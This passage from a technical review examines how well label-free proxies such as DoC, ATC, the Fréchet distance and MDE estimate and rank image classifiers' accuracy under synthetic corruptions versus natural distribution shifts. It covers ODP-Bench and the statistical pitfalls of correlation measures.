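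Across the altered copies, Spearman's rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91, so the simplest regression is a straight line, accuracy = w₀ + w₁ · FD. Fifty copies were enough to fit its two parameters well. Deng and Zheng also trained a small neural network that takes the distance, the mean features and a condensed version of the covariance. This network needed many more copies.

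They then applied both regressions to real datasets with the same 12 classes. They also ran the whole procedure on digit images, training a classifier on MNIST's handwritten digits and testing it on two other collections, USPS and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The table gives accuracies in per cent. Its last column shows a much simpler estimate, the share of images that the classifier labels with a confidence above 0.7.

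| Test set | True accuracy | Line fitted to Fréchet distance | Neural network | Confidence above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 10.1 |
| USPS | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 43.6 |
| PASCAL | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 |

The fitted line underestimates accuracy on Caltech by almost 14 points. Caltech's photographs show prominent objects against plain backgrounds, so they are easy to classify but very unlike COCO's cluttered scenes. The distance is therefore large even though accuracy is high. The neural network's estimate was closer, possibly because some of the altered copies also had plain backgrounds and high accuracy.

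The simple confidence estimate was more accurate than both regressions on the photographs but much less accurate on the digits. It also depended heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the root-mean-square error on the photographs from 1.5 to 7.0 points, and a user without target labels would not know which value to pick. ATC later addressed this by setting the threshold on labelled source data.

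Deng and Zheng state that their main assumption is that the alterations in the fitting copies approximate the variation in the real data. Five test sets are too few to show how often that holds. The method has still stayed in use. For example, *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (2024) also fits its line for meta-distribution energy on synthetic sets.

### Unseen corruptions and natural shifts

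The error on Caltech may have occurred because the fitting copies lacked the right alteration, or because natural shifts behave differently from alterations in general. Guillory and colleagues' experiment helps to separate these explanations, because they tested each fitted line both on corruptions that were not used to fit it and on natural shifts.

They used twelve ImageNet networks, from the old AlexNet to a 152-layer ResNet, and divided 26 shifts into groups:

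- Corruption group 1 has eleven types: three kinds of noise, four weather effects and four digital effects.
- Corruption group 2 has eight types: the four main blurs and the four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning.
- The natural group has six datasets: three versions of ImageNet-V2, a set of video frames, a set of sketches and a set of artistic renditions.
- ImageNet-A forms a group of its own.

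For each network and each proxy, they fitted a line on one group and measured its error on another. Where a test set contained only some of ImageNet's classes, they compared accuracy on it with source accuracy on the same classes. Most similar shifts are in the same group, but speckle noise, for example, is in group 2 while the other three kinds of noise are in group 1. Fitting on one corruption group and testing on the other is therefore a little easier than testing on entirely unseen kinds of corruption.

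The table shows the MAE in percentage points, averaged over the twelve networks. Average confidence and the plain version of DoC need no fitting, so their errors depend only on the test group.

| Fitted on | Tested on | DoC, fitted line | Fréchet distance, fitted line | DoC, plain subtraction | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions 1 | Corruptions 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
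| Corruptions 1 | Natural | 5.0 | 11.3 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| Corruptions 2 | Natural | 6.6 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| Natural | Corruptions 1 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Natural | Corruptions 2 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Corruptions 1 | ImageNet-A | 38.9 | 71.3 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| Natural | ImageNet-A | 29.3 | 69.1 | 47.4 | 47.6 |

When proxies are fitted on one group of corruptions and applied to the other, DoC and the Fréchet distance both have an error of 3.9 points, about half that of average confidence. This test alone therefore gives no reason to prefer DoC to the Fréchet distance. Almost every proxy does well on it, and only rotation prediction, with an error of 9.4 points, does worse than average confidence.

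When the same lines are applied to natural shifts, DoC's error rises only to 5.0, but the Fréchet distance's error rises from 3.9 to 11.3, which is worse than that of average confidence (9.2 in the paper's main text, 8.7 in its supplement). The Fréchet distance's error has a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so its deficit against average confidence is less certain than its deficit against DoC. The error of the classifier trained to tell source images from target images rises the most, from 5.2 on unseen corruptions to 33.5 on natural shifts. Assuming that accuracy had not changed would have given an error of 23.4.

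That failure occurred even though the measure correlates well with accuracy on the natural shifts. When Guillory and colleagues pooled all networks and plotted each measure against the true loss of accuracy, only the confidence-based measures had higher correlations. But fitting the best line through those points requires labels for the natural datasets. The line fitted on corruptions was different and gave poor estimates. A high correlation on the target shows only that some line would work there, and a user without target labels has to rely on the line fitted on other shifts.

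Fitting DoC on corruptions cut its error on natural shifts from 7.2 points, with plain subtraction, to 5.0. The size of the improvement depended on the corruptions, and fitting on group 2 lowered the error only to 6.6. Guillory and colleagues got similar results when they used a neural network instead of a linear regression.

DoC does just as badly in the opposite direction, when it is fitted on natural shifts and applied to corruptions. Its error on the second corruption group is 9.6 points, more than twice that of the plain subtraction. Both failures could be explained if a one-point drop in confidence goes with a larger drop in accuracy on natural shifts than on corruptions. A line fitted on corruptions would then overestimate accuracy on natural shifts, and a line fitted on natural shifts would underestimate accuracy on corruptions. The first prediction agrees with the observed errors,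 since the confidence-based estimates for natural shifts were too high for nearly every combination of network and dataset.

For the Fréchet distance, by contrast, a line fitted on natural shifts predicts accuracy on corruptions well, with errors of 4.5 and 5.6 points, but a line fitted on corruptions fails on natural shifts. This could happen if corruptions lie close to a line while natural datasets scatter widely around it. The fitted line would then be roughly right in both cases, but the distance would be a poor guide to accuracy on any single natural dataset.

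The error also varied widely among the natural datasets, which the average does not show. Average confidence was within five points of the true accuracy on the video frames and on the most-selected version of ImageNet-V2. Its error was much larger on the sketches and renditions, many of which are not photographs. DoC roughly halved the error on every natural dataset, but its error on these two was still larger than that of average confidence on any of the others. Three of the six natural datasets are versions of ImageNet-V2, and none comes from a new hospital or a later year, so the figure of 5.0 points is weak evidence about the error under those changes.

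### Models trained on altered images, and ImageNet-A

Some of the twelve networks were trained on altered images. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, and DeepAugment uses another neural network to distort the training images. For the network trained with both methods, DoC's fitted line was no better than average confidence on natural shifts. For the network trained with AugMix alone, the improvement over average confidence was much smaller than usual.

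This may be because training with AugMix and DeepAugment reduced the accuracy loss from corruptions more than the loss from natural shifts, which changed the relation between the two. An ordinary 50-layer ResNet lost 37 points on the corruptions and 25 on the natural shifts, while the network trained with those methods lost 20 on each. Guillory and colleagues offer the related explanation that they compared corrupted images with clean source images, which differ from the images such a network was trained on. In either case, a line that worked for one network doesn't guarantee that the method will work as well for another trained differently.

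ImageNet-A was far harder than any other dataset. Assuming that accuracy had not changed would give an error of about 87 points. Fitting DoC on the six natural datasets instead of on corruptions reduced its error from 38.9 points to 29.3. That is a large improvement from changing only the fitting data, but an error of 29 points is still too large for a hospital to rely on the estimate. The distance measures remained worse than average confidence even when fitted on natural data. The classifier that separates source from target images had an error of 111 points when fitted on corruptions, which is possible only because a straight line can predict accuracies below 0% or above 100%.

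ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong, so the errors models make on it are not typical of natural shifts. But it does show how much error a proxy can miss when the new images look ordinary and the model is confidently wrong.

### Searched photographs against corrupted copies

Six natural datasets are few for a regression. In *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023) built 180 datasets with the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For 143 of them, they searched seven image sites for each class under various colour settings, sometimes adding the word "cartoon", and removed wrong results by hand. They generated the other 37 with Stable Diffusion. Most of the datasets contain between 300 and 8,000 images. For comparison, they used 188 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of its re-collected test sets.

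Eight types of proxy were tested on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For a 44-layer ResNet, the mean error across all the proxies was 3.62 points on the corrupted datasets and 6.65 points on the new datasets.

| Test data for the 44-layer ResNet | Number of datasets | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted copies | 188 | 3.62 |
| Searched by class and colour | 95 | 5.26 |
| Generated by Stable Diffusion | 37 | 6.98 |
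| Searched by class and colour, with "cartoon" | 48 | 9.14 |
| All new datasets | 180 | 6.65 |

Cartoons account for much of the difference. Searches without the word "cartoon" had an error of 5.26 points, compared with 3.62 for the corrupted copies. This is the most relevant comparison for someone with ordinary photographs, because generated images are not natural shifts in Taori and colleagues' sense either, and some were deliberately prompted to show objects where they don't belong.

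To estimate accuracy on one of the new datasets, Sun and colleagues fitted a line on the other 179, so this experiment does not test transfer from corruptions. For a set of yellow objects from Bing, for example, the fitting data included yellow objects from Google and red objects from Bing. The error was 6.65 points even with many similar shifts in the fitting data. A line fitted only on corruptions might well do worse, but these results don't show by how much.

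The new datasets are also harder for two reasons unrelated to how their images look. Their class frequencies vary, while every corrupted copy keeps those of the original, and some of the new datasets are small. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2.3 points with 300 images and 0.4 with 10,000. When Sun and colleagues reduced the number of test images, the errors grew on both collections, but more on the new one.

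The new datasets did separate proxies that corruptions had made look alike. Averaged over 40 classifiers, the errors were as follows:

| Proxy | Corrupted copies | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models, adapted from Baek and colleagues | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Nuclear norm | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| ATC | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| DoC | 3.8 | 6.8 |

The best of these four methods beats the worst by half a point on the corrupted copies and by 2.3 points on the new datasets. The order is the same on both, so a researcher who chose by the corrupted copies would have picked the right method, but with little sign that the choice mattered. For the 44-layer ResNet alone, the researcher would have picked the wrong one. The share of images with confidence above 0.9 was the best proxy on its corrupted copies, but the agreement method had the lowest error on the new datasets.

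Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers on a different set of images of the CIFAR-10 classes, collected from Flickr. Most proxies then had lower errors on the new datasets than when the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, but these errors were still well above those on the corrupted copies. The errors therefore depend partly on how far the test images are from the training set, and not only on whether a program altered them. The cartoons fit this explanation, since they have the largest Fréchet distances from CIFAR-10 and the largest errors.

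### Where natural shifts gave lower errors

Some comparisons do not favour corruptions. Garg and colleagues tested ATC and the plain version of DoC, neither of which needs a line fitted on one kind of shift and applied to another. The table compares the two methods' errors, in points, for a 121-layer DenseNet after temperature scaling.

| Source data | ATC, natural | ATC, corrupted | DoC, natural | DoC, corrupted |
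|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 1.5 | 2.7 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 0.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 7.9 |

ATC and every other proxy in the comparison have lower errors on natural shifts than on corruptions in all three rows. The largest difference, 0.8 against 4.9 points, is partly due to temperature scaling. Without it, ATC's errors on the full ImageNet were 2.1 on natural shifts and 2.6 on corruptions, and a version of ATC that uses confidence instead of entropy had a slightly higher error on natural shifts (3.9) than on corruptions (3.3).

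ATC also did well on some shifts in datasets that were not designed to resemble ImageNet. Its error was 2.7 points on FMoW's satellite images from later years and various regions, and 4.5 points on RxRx1's cell images from new laboratory batches. On RxRx1, however, average confidence was almost as accurate, with an error of 4.8 points.

These figures count against the claim that natural shifts are always harder, but a proxy's error also depends on how far accuracy drops. A proxy that detects exactly 80% of any drop will be off by one point when accuracy falls by five points, and by eight when it falls by 40. Its error is much lower on the milder shift, even though it detects the same share of the drop on both.

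Corruption sets go up to the highest severity, so they include many severe changes. Three of the four natural datasets for the full ImageNet are versions of ImageNet-V2, where the changes are smaller. On the most-selected version, average accuracy rose slightly, so using the source accuracy as the estimate would work about as well there as many proxies. Every proxy in the comparison had lower errors on the natural datasets, which suggests that these datasets were easier rather than that ATC was especially suited to them.

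One way to adjust for this is to divide a proxy's error by the error of assuming that accuracy has not changed. This is possible for the results of Guillory and colleagues, who report that baseline. All the lines in this table come from the first corruption group.

| | Second corruption group | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Error if accuracy is assumed unchanged | 32.8 points | 23.4 points |
| DoC, as a share of that error | 12% | 21% |
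| Average confidence | 23% | 39% |
| Fréchet distance | 12% | 48% |

DoC's error was only 1.1 points higher on natural shifts than on corruptions, but it was nearly twice as large as a share of the accuracy drop. Garg and colleagues' table lists errors but not accuracy drops, so readers cannot tell from it whether ATC would keep its advantage on natural shifts if errors were measured as a share of the drop.

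Which figure matters depends on the purpose. A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier cares about the absolute error, however mild the shift. A researcher testing whether a proxy works on a kind of shift also has to consider the size of the drop in accuracy, because almost any proxy would look good on harmless shifts.

### Groups that the model has never seen

ATC's errors rise sharply when the target contains new subpopulations. Garg and colleagues tested this on the four BREEDS datasets by using the same 99 shifts twice, once with subpopulations from the training data and once with new ones. The main difference between the two tests is therefore whether the model was trained on the same subpopulations, such as breeds of dog.

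| Dataset | ATC, familiar groups | ATC, new groups | DoC by subtraction, new groups | DoC with a fitted line, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 21.2 | 8.6 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 25.4 | 12.3 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 25.7 | 13.7 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 29.3 | 18.1 |

ATC's error rises from 4.2 points to 11.4 on Living-17, which covers 17 classes of living things, and reaches 18.3 on Nonliving-26. Larger accuracy drops may explain part of the increase here too, but an error this large would make the estimate of little use for most decisions.

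The last column shows another test of transfer, in which Garg and colleagues fitted DoC's line on the shifted images of familiar groups, nearly all of them corrupted, and applied it to the new groups. The column's figures come from a separate calculation, in which the plain subtraction had slightly different errors. Fitting cut DoC's error by 39% to 61%, so corrupted images of familiar groups were useful for estimating accuracy on new groups. But the relation between DoC's estimate and the true accuracy was visibly different for familiar and new groups, and the remaining errors ranged from 8.6 to 18.1 points.

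Corrupting the validation images more heavily would not have revealed this problem, because blurring a photograph of a familiar breed can make it harder to recognise but does not turn it into a photograph of an unfamiliar breed.

### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

The transfer experiments are several years old. Guillory and colleagues used only convolutional networks, none trained on the very large image-text datasets used for models such as CLIP. Later papers have repeated parts of this work with newer proxies.

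Some papers report results separately for different kinds of shift, which makes failures easier to see. *ALSA* (2025) gives separate errors for natural, subpopulation, synthetic and domain shifts. *ODD* (2025) reports how often an accuracy estimate stays at or below the true accuracy, alongside the MAE. This is useful because MAE counts overestimates and underestimates equally, although overestimates are more dangerous, and Guillory and colleagues' errors on natural shifts were mostly overestimates. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that most recent studies of calibration under shift also rely only on a limited range of synthetic changes, and instead tests shifts that come from new locations, medical devices and experimental protocols.

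Li and colleagues' 2026 evaluation of FRAP is the closest repetition of Garg and colleagues' tests. FRAP narrowly led on average but was the best method on only six of the 18 groups of test data, so a new proxy with the best average can still be the wrong choice for most individual shifts. When SigLIP replaced CLIP as the outside reference, FRAP's average error rose to 7.3 points and it fell behind COTT.

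In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust temperature scaling, DoC and ATC separately for each class, because a model trained on unbalanced data tends to be too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. A single correction for all classes can make the overall accuracy estimate right on the source while leaving both errors in place, so the estimate becomes inaccurate when the class frequencies change. They tested their method on six tasks and 6,572 test settings, including medical images, and it reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

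Both of these 2026 methods use labels only from the source data, so users don't have to choose a set of corruptions to fit on. Neither study therefore repeats, with current models, the experiment of fitting a proxy on corruptions and applying it to natural shifts.

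## Ranking many models: results by type of shift

A hospital choosing among several classifiers needs a proxy that puts them in the right order.

Yu and colleagues built ODP-Bench to test how well proxies rank models by accuracy, using 1,444 trained models, 29 shifted test datasets and ten proxies. They left out proxies that require training an additional model, such as rotation prediction. For each dataset, they computed every proxy for every model in a pool trained on the matching source data, then used Spearman's ρ to compare each proxy's ranking with the true one. They call a proxy "effective" on a dataset if ρ is above 0.7.

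The pool of models differs by dataset. Yu and colleagues used 109 public networks for ImageNet. They trained 19 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 36 for CIFAR-100, three times each. Some other datasets consist of several domains, such as PACS, which has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For these, they held out one or two domains at a time as the target, trained on the rest, and averaged the correlations.

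### Corruptions, backgrounds, styles and subpopulations

The table covers the 27 image datasets and leaves out two text datasets. The last column averages nine proxies and omits meta-distribution energy (MDE), whose correlations are mostly negative.

| Type of shift | Effective proxies on each dataset, out of ten | Average ρ without MDE |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption | CIFAR-10-C 9, CIFAR-100-C 9, ImageNet-C 4, TinyImageNet-C 2 | 0.76 |
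| New backgrounds | NICO++ 9 | 0.87 |
| Unusual viewpoints | ObjectNet 5 | 0.76 |
| Artistic style | OfficeHome 5, PACS 5, ImageNet sketches 4, ImageNet renditions 4, DomainNet 2 | 0.65 |
| Photographs from another collection | ImageNet-V2 5, CIFAR-10.1 4, CIFAR-10.2 4, STL-10 4, CINIC-10 4, VLCS 1 | 0.55 |
| New hospitals, places, times and laboratory batches | Six datasets, from 0 to 6 | 0.36 |
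| Photographs that a classifier got wrong | ImageNet-A 1 | 0.32 |
| Subpopulations | Waterbirds 1, CheXpert 1, CelebA 0 | −0.06 |

The average is 0.76 on the corrupted datasets and 0.46 on the 23 natural ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that current proxies do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

However, some natural datasets have as many effective proxies as corrupted ones, or more. NICO++, which contains photographs of 60 classes in settings such as grass, rock, water and dim light, has as many as CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet each have one more than ImageNet-C. TinyImageNet-C, a corrupted dataset, has fewer than 14 of the 23 natural datasets. The type of natural shift matters more than whether a shift is natural, since the averages range from 0.87 for new backgrounds to slightly below zero for subpopulations.

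On the subpopulation datasets, the target is the group on which models usually do worst, such as blond men in CelebA. Confidence optimal transport (COT) has a correlation of −0.92 on CelebA and −0.96 on Waterbirds, so it ranks the models in nearly the reverse order of their accuracy. Yu and colleagues suspect this happens because models are overconfident about certain groups.

The counts also depend on the threshold. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.75 would reduce the count on CIFAR-100-C from nine to seven, and the counts on CIFAR-10.1, STL-10 and CINIC-10 from four to two. The counts on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C would not change.

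Counting by proxy instead of by dataset shows a clear division:

| Proxy | Effective on corrupted datasets, out of 4 | Effective on natural image datasets, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models | 4 | 14 |
| COTT | 4 | 14 |
| ATC | 3 | 14 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 3 | 12 |
| Nuclear norm | 2 | 5 |
| Feature dispersion | 2 | 5 |
| COT | 2 | 5 |
| DoC | 2 | 3 |
| MaNo | 2 | 2 |
| MDE | 0 | 0 |

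The first four proxies are effective on more than half of the natural datasets, while each of the others is effective on less than a quarter. CIFAR-10-C does little to separate these two groups, because nine proxies have correlations between 0.82 and 0.99 on it. On ImageNet-C, the only effective proxies are the same four that do best on natural shifts, so choosing proxies by their ImageNet-C results would have worked well even though its images are synthetic.

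Three of the four (agreement, COTT and ATC) also use labelled source data. When a shift is mild, models probably rank similarly on the source and the target, so these methods have an advantage. On ImageNet-V2, ATC has a correlation of 0.99, while the nuclear norm, which uses no source labels, has only 0.26. Source accuracy is not among the ten proxies, so we cannot tell from the benchmark how much ATC adds to source accuracy. Neighbourhood invariance does well without source labels, so this advantage cannot be the whole explanation.

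### MDE's sign, and the severity of the corruptions

Yu and colleagues sort their datasets by the average correlation over all ten proxies, but MDE distorts that average. On CIFAR-10-C, MDE's correlation of −0.832 lowers the average from 0.92 to 0.746. Their chart comparing synthetic with natural shifts leaves out MDE, so it covers a different set of proxies from the table of averages.

A strongly negative correlation can still be useful. *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* uses MDE as the input to a regression, which can fit a negative slope as easily as a positive one. MDE would be effective on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and three natural datasets if its sign were reversed. But a user who ranks models without target labels has to know the sign in advance. MDE's correlation is negative on 23 of the 29 datasets and positive on the other six, including CheXpert's chest X-rays, where it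 is 0.535.

The corrupted datasets are not directly comparable with each other either. Yu and colleagues used all five severities of CIFAR-10-C but, to save computation, only severity 5 of ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C. When they separately tested neighbourhood invariance on these two ImageNet sets, its correlation fell as severity rose. Their severity-5 results therefore probably understate how well this proxy does on milder corruptions. TinyImageNet-C also combines corruption with a loss of resolution, because its images are only 64 by 64 pixels and the networks tested on it were trained on the full ImageNet.

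### The same images with different pools

Averages over all the datasets mix differences between shifts with differences between pools. Comparing datasets that share a pool removes the second kind. These are again averages over the nine proxies other than MDE:

| Pool | Corrupted datasets | Natural datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 57 CIFAR-10 networks | CIFAR-10-C 0.92 | CIFAR-10.1 0.62, CIFAR-10.2 0.62, STL-10 0.54, CINIC-10 0.49 |
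| 109 ImageNet networks | ImageNet-C 0.70, TinyImageNet-C 0.56 | ObjectNet 0.76, sketches 0.66, ImageNet-V2 0.65, renditions 0.57, video frames 0.43, ImageNet-A 0.32 |

The difference between corrupted and natural images averages 0.35 for the CIFAR-10 networks but is only 0.06 for the ImageNet networks (0.63 against 0.57). Much of the overall contrast therefore comes from the two CIFAR corruption sets at one end and natural shifts outside ImageNet at the other. The ImageNet difference may be smaller partly because only severity 5 was used.

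The composition of a pool also affects what a high correlation means. NICO++ has 30 models for each choice of target, but these come from only six recipes. Yu and colleagues combined two architectures with three kinds of pretraining and trained each combination with five random seeds. Suppose that the recipes differ clearly in accuracy, and that a proxy puts them in the right order but orders the five seeds within each recipe at random. Each model is then off by some number of ranks d, and the average of d² is 4. With 30 models,

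ρ = 1 − 6 · (30 · 4) / (30 · 899) ≈ 0.97.

ATC's correlation on NICO++ is 0.970. A proxy could reach this value by ordering the six recipes correctly, even if it could not pick the best of five similar models. The same applies to the subpopulation datasets, which also have 30 models from six recipes. A proxy that reversed the order of the recipes would score about −0.97, so COT's −0.96 on Waterbirds does not necessarily mean that it failed separately on each of the 30 models.

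Deng and colleagues ran a similar ranking experiment with other pools of models, and some of their results are the opposite of those in ODP-Bench. For CIFAR-10, they used 65 networks and only one corrupted dataset, with Gaussian noise at severity 5. The natural dataset in the comparison below is CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs.

| Proxy | Corrupted images, 57 networks | Strong noise, 65 networks | CINIC-10, 57 networks | CINIC-10, 65 networks |
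|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| DoC | 0.88 | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.85 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

With the 57 networks, ATC ranks models better on corrupted images than on natural ones, but with the 65 networks it does far better on natural images. The difference between the pools may not explain the whole reversal, because the corrupted datasets also differ: one has 19 corruption types and the other has a single severe one. On CINIC-10, however, DoC's rankings go from useless to good when the pool changes.

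On ImageNet-V2, the nuclear norm's correlation with accuracy differs just as much between pools of models. It is 0.26 across ODP-Bench's 109 networks and 0.94 across the pool of Deng and colleagues, which contains 180 public networks and 90 models that match images to text. A wider range of accuracies in the larger pool might explain part of the difference.

The training method also affects the correlation. Yu and colleagues retrained their PACS models with four methods meant to improve accuracy under shift and tested them on the same target images. COT's correlation was 0.50 with ordinary training and 0.80 with Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images. MaNo's rose from 0.49 to 0.79 with a method called RSC. A hospital that uses classifiers from manufacturers with different training methods therefore cannot assume that a published correlation will hold for its own models.

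### Why the spread of accuracies changes the correlation

A correlation depends on how much the true accuracies differ, even if the proxy's errors stay the same size. Suppose a proxy equals the true accuracy plus independent noise with standard deviation τ, and the true accuracies have standard deviation σ. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two is then

r = σ / √(σ² + τ²).

The next table sets the noise at 3 points and varies only the spread of the accuracies. The Spearman column assumes that the accuracies and noise are both normally distributed.

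| Standard deviation of true accuracies | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.4 points |
| 5 points | 0.86 | 0.85 | 2.4 points |
| 3 points | 0.71 | 0.69 | 2.4 points |
| 2 points | 0.55 | 0.54 | 2.4 points |

The proxy is equally accurate in every row, but it would count as effective in the first two and not the last two. It would need noise of only 0.4 points to reach a Pearson correlation of 0.98 in the last row.

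A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the models' accuracies, which ODP-Bench's main results table does not list. Strong corruption may separate robust networks from fragile ones that have similar accuracy on ordinary photographs. If so, CIFAR-10-C would give higher correlations than CIFAR-10.1 even for a proxy that made errors of the same size on both. But noise and a narrow range of accuracies can only move a correlation towards zero, so they cannot explain the strongly negative values on the subpopulation datasets.

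The low correlation in the last row reflects a practical difficulty as well as a statistical artefact. A hospital choosing among models whose accuracies lie within a few points needs a more precise proxy than a hospital choosing between good and terrible models, although it also loses less if it picks the wrong model.

Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tested how the range of accuracies affects ranking on text. They trained a second model to predict which examples a classifier gets wrong, and used these predictions to rank 15 domains by the classifier's accuracy. In one experiment, they replaced the classifier's real results with artificial ones, in which the first domain had no errors and each following domain had more. As the gap between the best and worst domain grew, the rank correlation rose from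 roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

Their real data show the same pattern. For tweets from 15 American cities, the accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and an error predictor based on the language model Llama 3.1 8B has an average rank correlation of 0.63. For reviews of 15 types of Amazon product, the standard deviation is only 1.5 points and the correlation 0.39. The datasets also differ in other ways. With Gemma 3 12B, the correlation falls from 0.64 for the tweets to −0.02 for the reviews, a larger drop than the narrower range alone would be likely to cause. Rammouz and colleagues also found that the rankings were more stable when they added errors only to examples that the second model already predicted would be wrong than when they added errors at random.

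### One model on many corrupted copies

The range effect is especially strong when researchers test a single model on many corrupted copies of one dataset. For example, a classifier might classify 90%, 85%, 78%, 65% and 50% of images correctly as fog increases from severity 1 to 5. These accuracies have a standard deviation of 14.5 points, close to the value in the first row of the table above. Including the weakest and strongest corruptions therefore makes a high correlation likely even for a fairly noisy proxy.

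The results in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* fit this. For each of three CIFAR-10 networks, the paper correlates proxies with accuracy across the 95 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Averaged over the three networks, Spearman's correlation is 0.956 for ATC, 0.985 for both average confidence and the Fréchet distance, and 0.989 for MDE, so almost any of these proxies would look excellent on this test. ODP-Bench instead compares different networks on CIFAR-10-C and reports a correlation of −0.832 for MDE. The opposite signs may come from the change of design or from different sign conventions, but a high correlation for single networks doesn't show that a proxy can rank several.

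Severity alone can also produce a correlation. In the fog example, the severity number ranks the five datasets perfectly, although it contains no information about the classifier. A proxy that measured only how foggy the images were would do just as well, but it would give a robust classifier and a fragile one the same score on the same images. It would also be no help with a shift that doesn't involve fog, such as a move to a new hospital.

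R² is not always high, however. Deng and colleagues measured it for individual networks across the 95 datasets of ImageNet-C. ATC's R² was 0.977 for a vision transformer and for a DenseNet, but only 0.409 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The nuclear norm had an R² above 0.96 for all three. A corruption benchmark can therefore reveal a weak proxy if researchers include enough different networks and report them separately.

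The 95 corrupted datasets also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Fog at severity 3 resembles fog at severity 4, and all the datasets contain the same original photographs. A wrong label on one original is repeated in all 95 datasets, and if the photographs happen to suit a proxy unusually well, all 95 points benefit. A close fit to a line therefore does not show how far the line would move with new photographs.

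The effect on statistical certainty can be large. Suppose that a study finds a Pearson correlation of 0.90. The usual 95% confidence interval, which assumes independent and normally distributed observations, depends on how many observations the 95 datasets are worth:

| Number of independent observations | 95% confidence interval for r = 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 95, one for each dataset | 0.85 to 0.93 |
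| 19, one for each corruption type | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 4, one for each family of corruptions | −0.45 to 1.00 |

The right number is unknown, probably lies between 4 and 95, and depends on the claim being made. The 95 datasets provide a lot of evidence about these corruptions of these photographs but only a little about corruptions in general, and they include no data from a natural shift such as a new hospital.

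The models in a pool are also not fully independent tests of a proxy. Some may be copies of one architecture trained with different seeds, and networks trained on the same images tend to make some of the same mistakes.

### When R² and rank correlation disagree

Yu and colleagues use three cases to argue for rank correlation over R². In the case mentioned earlier, MaNo has an R² of 0.912 but a ρ of only 0.475 on the real-world photographs of OfficeHome. Several models have accuracies below 40% on these photographs, and the fitted line mostly reflects the distance between these outliers and the rest.

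This effect can be strong. In an invented pool of 27 models, accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and the proxy has noise of 3 points, which gives an R² of about 0.31. Adding three models that are 40 points worse raises R² to about 0.94, although the proxy is no better at choosing among the good models. Spearman's correlation rises only from about 0.54 to 0.66, because it depends on ranks, and an outlier can rank no lower than last.

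On the art paintings of PACS, MDE has an R² of 0.881 and a ρ of −0.911. Its scores are close to linear in accuracy, but they fall as accuracy rises, so choosing the model with the highest score would mean choosing one of the least accurate.

Feature dispersion has the opposite problem on OfficeHome's product pictures, with an R² of 0.475 but a ρ of 0.793. The scores generally rise with accuracy, but not along a straight line. This doesn't matter for ranking, but it would matter to a hospital that wanted to estimate accuracy from the scores with a fitted straight line.

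### Finding the best models

Spearman's correlation gives every part of the ranking equal weight, but someone choosing a model cares mainly about the top. Yu and colleagues therefore also measure the share of models in a proxy's top 10% that are also in the true top 10%, and the rank correlation within the proxy's top 10%. For pools of fewer than 100 models, they use the top ten instead.

| Proxy and dataset | ρ over all models | Share of proxy's top models in the true top | ρ within the proxy's top models |
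|---|---|---|---|
| MaNo on ImageNet-A | 0.417 | 0.818 | 0.927 |
| ATC on NICO++, with water and outdoor scenes as target | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.455 |

Most networks do badly on ImageNet-A, and MaNo fails to put these weak networks in order. But it identifies nine of the best eleven and ranks its top eleven almost correctly. Someone who wanted a good model for ImageNet-A would have been well served by a proxy that ODP-Bench counts as ineffective there. (Yu and colleagues give MaNo's overall correlation as 0.417 in this comparison and as 0.209 in their main table, but either value is well below 0.7.)

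ATC has the reverse pattern on NICO++, with a nearly perfect overall ranking but a much less reliable one among its top ten. Part of this drop is expected, since the top models differ less in accuracy than the whole pool does.

MaNo's share of 0.818 is further above chance than the similar share of 0.800. On average, a random choice of 11 models from 109 would contain about 10% of the true top 11, while a random choice of ten from 30 would contain a third of the true top ten. Both correlations within the top group come from only ten or eleven models, so a few swaps in rank would change them considerably.

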